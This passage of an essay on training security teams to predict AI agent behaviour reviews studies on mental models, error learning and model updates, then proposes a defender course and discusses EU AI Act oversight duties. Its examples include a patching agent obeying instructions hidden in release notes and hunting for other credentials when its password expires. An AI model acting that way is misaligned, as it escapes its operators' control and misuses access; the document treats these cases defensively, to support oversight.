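The varied group took longer to identify several of the faults during practice, so an instructor who judged the methods by how smoothly practice went would probably have chosen the worse one. The researchers ran the tests shortly after practice, so nobody knows how long the advantage would have lasted.

A security team could practise with predictable or varied exercises. In a predictable exercise, the trainer announces that the patching agent will follow an instruction hidden in some release notes, and the team practises withdrawing the agent's access five times in a row. In a varied exercise, the team knows only that something will go wrong, which could be the agent following a hidden instruction, finding a stray token or behaving differently after an update. Varied practice may help security teams less than it helped pilots, because the simulated aircraft followed the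 same physics on every run, while an agent may respond differently to the same situation.

### Fifteen minutes on how a recommender works

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a short lesson on how a machine-learning system works helps ordinary users. The system, AuPair, was an internet radio station that chose songs and let listeners adjust its choices. All 62 participants had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and about half had another 15 minutes on how AuPair worked.

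Part of the extra lesson explained how AuPair found similar artists. It compared the words that people used to describe them, and gave each word a weight by a standard method called tf-idf:

weight = tf × log(N / n)

Here tf is how often the word appears in texts about an artist, N is the number of artists, and n is the number of artists whose texts contain the word. Suppose there are 5,300 artists, and "oldies" appears in texts about 1,000 of them but "Merseybeat" in texts about only 20. With natural logarithms, each mention of "oldies" counts 1.7 and each mention of "Merseybeat" 5.6. A listener who knows this can predict that asking for "Merseybeat" will change what the station plays more than asking for "oldies" will.

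Participants then answered six multiple-choice questions that required predicting how the system would respond to a command, such as which of four actions would best make the station play more artists similar to the Beatles. The group with the extra lesson did significantly better, both straight away and after five days of using AuPair at home.

Using the system didn't teach the other group what it had missed. The group's scores hardly changed over the five days, but its average confidence in its understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, about the same as the trained group's. On the phaser panel, people without a diagram had caught up by trial and error, but a light showed them at once whether they had succeeded. A listener who changes a setting in AuPair only hears a different song, which might have come up anyway. Administrators who work with an assistant for months may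 also become more confident in their predictions without predicting more accurately.

The extra lesson didn't make listeners significantly more satisfied with their stations. Kulesza and colleagues stress that people whose understanding improved most during the study found adjusting AuPair more worth the effort. But improved understanding accounts for only 7% of the variation in how worthwhile people found it, and the correlation doesn't show which caused which.

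The researchers chose the lesson's content by going through every action a user could take and explaining how AuPair would respond, so the facts they taught were relevant in Kieras and Bovair's sense. A trainer could do the same for the software around an AI agent, such as its tools and tokens, but no one can write a formula like tf-idf that predicts whether the model will obey instructions in an email.

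### Learning a tool's mistakes from feedback

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn to tell when an AI is wrong if nobody explains it to them. They built a game in which players inspect objects on an assembly line with an AI assistant called Marvin. For each object, Marvin recommends a verdict, and the player either accepts it or presses a button to compute the right answer. Accepting earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong, while computing earns nothing.

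Players can't learn to judge the objects themselves, because the game generates the correct verdicts at random. They can only learn which objects Marvin gets wrong, such as small circles. Accepting Marvin's answer is worthwhile only if the chance that it is right exceeds 80%, so each choice is a crude forecast of whether Marvin is right.

A player earns 4 cents for accepting a correct answer from Marvin and loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. If Marvin is right about 80 of 100 objects, a player who always accepts ends up with nothing. A player who knows exactly which objects Marvin gets wrong earns $3.20, and one who has noticed only half of the errors earns $1.60. One player was in this last position for a while, distrusting Marvin only on small red circles, although it was wrong about small circles of any colour. The player worked this out after losing money on several small blue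 circles.

On average, players got closer to the best possible choices as the game went on. They did better when one simple rule described all of Marvin's errors than when there were two. Errors that followed a rule only some of the time were also harder to learn. (The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who weren't trying, so the average player may have learned less than the results suggest.)

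Learning is easier in the game than in a security operations centre, because players always find out immediately whether they chose well. The random errors are a particular problem for anyone working with a language model, because even a diligent operator may find no rule that separates an agent's good runs from its bad ones.

### When an update changes the mistakes

A player's knowledge of Marvin's mistakes is useful only while Marvin keeps making them. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues replaced Marvin halfway through a 150-round game with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. For some players, the new version made only errors that the old one would also have made. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for instance, it was now wrong only about small blue squares. These players' scores improved. For others, the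 new version made new kinds of error, and they scored lower than they would have without the update.

An update can make Marvin more accurate and still lower a player's earnings. Suppose a player has learned exactly which 20 of every 100 objects Marvin gets wrong, and the update fixes those errors but introduces 15 new ones. A player who carries on as before computes the 20 objects that Marvin can now handle and accepts Marvin's answers on the other 80, 15 of which are wrong. Earnings per 100 objects fall from $3.20 to $0.20 (65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents).

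Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what users could rely on:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

C is 1 when the update introduces no new errors. In the example above, it is 65/80, or 0.81. The researchers also simulated updates to two kinds of model that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The new versions were all more accurate, but C ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. These updates were unusually drastic, because the old versions were trained on 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000.

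Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = L + λD

L is the ordinary loss, which measures the model's errors. D counts the loss only on cases that the old version got right, and λ sets how heavily D counts. In the simulations, developers could usually avoid some of the new errors with only a small drop in accuracy, but avoiding nearly all of them could make the model noticeably less accurate.

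A security team can't retrain a vendor's model, but it can calculate C. Before switching versions, it runs both on a few hundred old alerts for which it knows the right answers. The alerts that only the new version gets wrong are good material for a short briefing. With a language model, the team has to run each alert several times, since a single wrong answer may be bad luck. This check can't reveal new errors on kinds of attack missing from those alerts.

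### Teaching people where a model fails

A trainer who already knows a tool's weak spots could tell operators about them directly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls such information "behaviour descriptions", which are details of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases.

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), crowd workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages with help from a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty of them first worked through nine examples, each from a different topic, and wrote down what they had learned. In the test, they could answer a question themselves or let the AI answer. They could not see its answer before choosing, so they had to predict whether it would be right.

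Only half of the 50 participants drew the right lessons. Others wrote lessons that were irrelevant or too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when it was good at musicians. Those who drew the right lessons scored 62.8 out of 100 in the test, compared with 53.5 for the rest, but they may also have been more careful or able.

Even the half of the participants who had noted the right lessons often ignored their notes. If everyone had let the AI answer only on its good topics, its answers would have scored close to 100. For the participants with the right lessons, they scored 53.4, only slightly above the 46.7 the AI scored on all the test questions. As a group, the taught workers scored 58.2, about the same as an untaught group at 57.6, but the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers before deciding.

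In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested an improved version with real AI models. A program searched for groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. In a lesson on each group, participants tried an example, found out whether they and the AI had been right, and read a rule about when to rely on the AI, with more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

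One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs, and another was to answer exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a model from 2022.

| Who decided | Traffic lights correct | Exam questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after practice and feedback but no rules | 80.4% | not tested |
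| Person with AI, advice on each case but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons helped with traffic lights but not with exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that people who practiced without rules didn't do significantly better than people who had no lessons, and conclude that the rules may explain the improvement. But practice with rules beat practice without them by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance with about 50 people per group. Much of the improvement may have come from trying examples and seeing the results.

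A description of an AI's failures can be true but hard to use. All participants saw a card with the AI's accuracy on different kinds of photograph, including 62% for those with one to four traffic lights and 86% for those with none. Someone trying to find out whether a photograph contains a traffic light can't tell which figure applies. Similarly, it doesn't help an analyst much to know that a detector misses well-disguised attacks. It would be more useful to know that it misses attacks in compressed attachments, because the analyst can see the attachment.

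### What the experiments measured

The experiments taught different things, and four of the six measured prediction at least in part.

| Experiment | What people learned about | Did it measure prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots in the simulator | Faults and a principle for handling them | No, it measured how they handled a new emergency |
| Kulesza and colleagues | Internals | Partly, through questions about which action would have a given effect |
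| Bansal and colleagues, on learning errors | Failure patterns, from feedback alone | Yes, through the choice to accept or compute |
| Bansal and colleagues, on updates | Failure patterns, from feedback alone | Yes, in the same way |
| *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* | Failure patterns, from chosen examples | Yes, since the AI's answer was hidden |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Failure patterns, from examples and rules | No, it measured correct decisions and reliance on the AI |

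None of the six studies compared a lesson on a system's internals with a lesson on the same system's failure patterns, so they can't show which a trainer should teach first. They are also all several years old, and none involved an AI agent or an attacker.

No published trial seems to have trained security staff and then measured how well they predicted what an AI system would do, and more recent work fills little of this gap. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error. The Finnish students who trained small language models in their browsers in 2026 learned how the models work internally, but their teachers assessed explanations, not predictions. Rajhans's 2025 trial included security analysts, but it tested ways of displaying explanations rather than a course.

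### What a course for defenders could contain

A framework from industrial psychology offers a sensible syllabus. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, worked with Ron Besuijen and others to study the mental models of eight panel operators in the petrochemical industry. They first defined a mental model as someone's understanding of how a thing works. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* recounts that the operators' knowledge didn't fit that definition, so the researchers widened it to four parts: how the system works, how it fails, how to work around its failures, and how people get confused by it. Klein, quoted by Farnam Street, describes the last part as anticipating confusion among the people one will work with.

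For the patching agent, a course built on these four parts might look like this:

| Part | What defenders could learn | A question to practise on |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Outside text and instructions enter the same context, and the agent's tokens decide what it can change | Anyone can edit the release notes the agent reads. What could they get it to do? |
| How it fails | An agent that meets an obstacle may use any credential it can find | The agent's password has expired. In how many of 20 runs will it look for another? |
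| Workarounds | How to withdraw its access, restore files and install patches by hand | If you cancel this token now, which of the agent's actions will still go through? |
| Confusions | Colleagues may think a test environment is sealed off, or take the agent's apology as an explanation | What will the night shift believe after reading the agent's own report? |

Each course in the experiments covered one or two of these parts. Technical training is most likely to leave out the part about confusion, even though that part matters in real incidents. PocketOS's founder misunderstood what a token could do, and Railway's dashboard had given its users a false idea of how deletion worked.

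The matrix describes what eight experienced operators knew. It isn't evidence that people who study all four parts become better at predicting a system, and it may not transfer from petrochemical plants to AI agents that read emails from strangers. Still, a team can check the answer to each question in the last column. The trainer collects written forecasts, runs the agent 20 times on a copy of the system and gives everyone a Brier score. Klein also liked the idea of a decision journal, in which staff record what they decided and what they wanted to achieve. Adding a forecast to each entry would give a team similar practice during ordinary work.

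Such a course could also serve as the missing experiment. A company could randomly assign 40 analysts to predictable or varied exercises, with the same total time for each group. A month later, all of them would forecast what the agent will do in 20 new situations, ten that combine problems from the course and ten unrelated to it. If varied practice works for analysts as it did for pilots, the analysts who had it should forecast better, mainly in the situations that combine problems from the course. Repeating the test after the vendor's next update would show how quickly the training goes out of date.

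### Exercises and legal duties

Most of the training now available to defenders consists of tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented incident and decide what they would do. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024, with more than 50 experts from government and industry, and a second one that September. It used the experience to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents.

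A scripted exercise can reveal that nobody knows who may switch an agent off or whom to call at the vendor. It is less useful for practising prediction, because whoever writes the scenario decides what the AI does. Participants who predict something else can't find out whether a real system would have done it. Organisers could fix this by running a real agent on a test system and asking participants to predict each step before it happens. CISA's exercises aimed to improve coordination, and there appears to be no published test of whether they improved anyone's predictions.

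Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", watch for unexpected performance, and override or stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much. Article 26 will require organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

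These duties have not started yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Most alert-sorting tools will probably fall outside these rules, because the Act's preamble excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure, one of the main high-risk categories. Security staff are more likely to encounter the duty when they help supervise another department's system, such as one that screens job applicants and reads whatever they send.

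The Act doesn't prescribe a test of whether an overseer understands a system's limits. An employer could perhaps comply with a slide presentation and a signature. It could instead ask overseers to predict what the system will do with 20 unfamiliar applications, then run the applications through the system.
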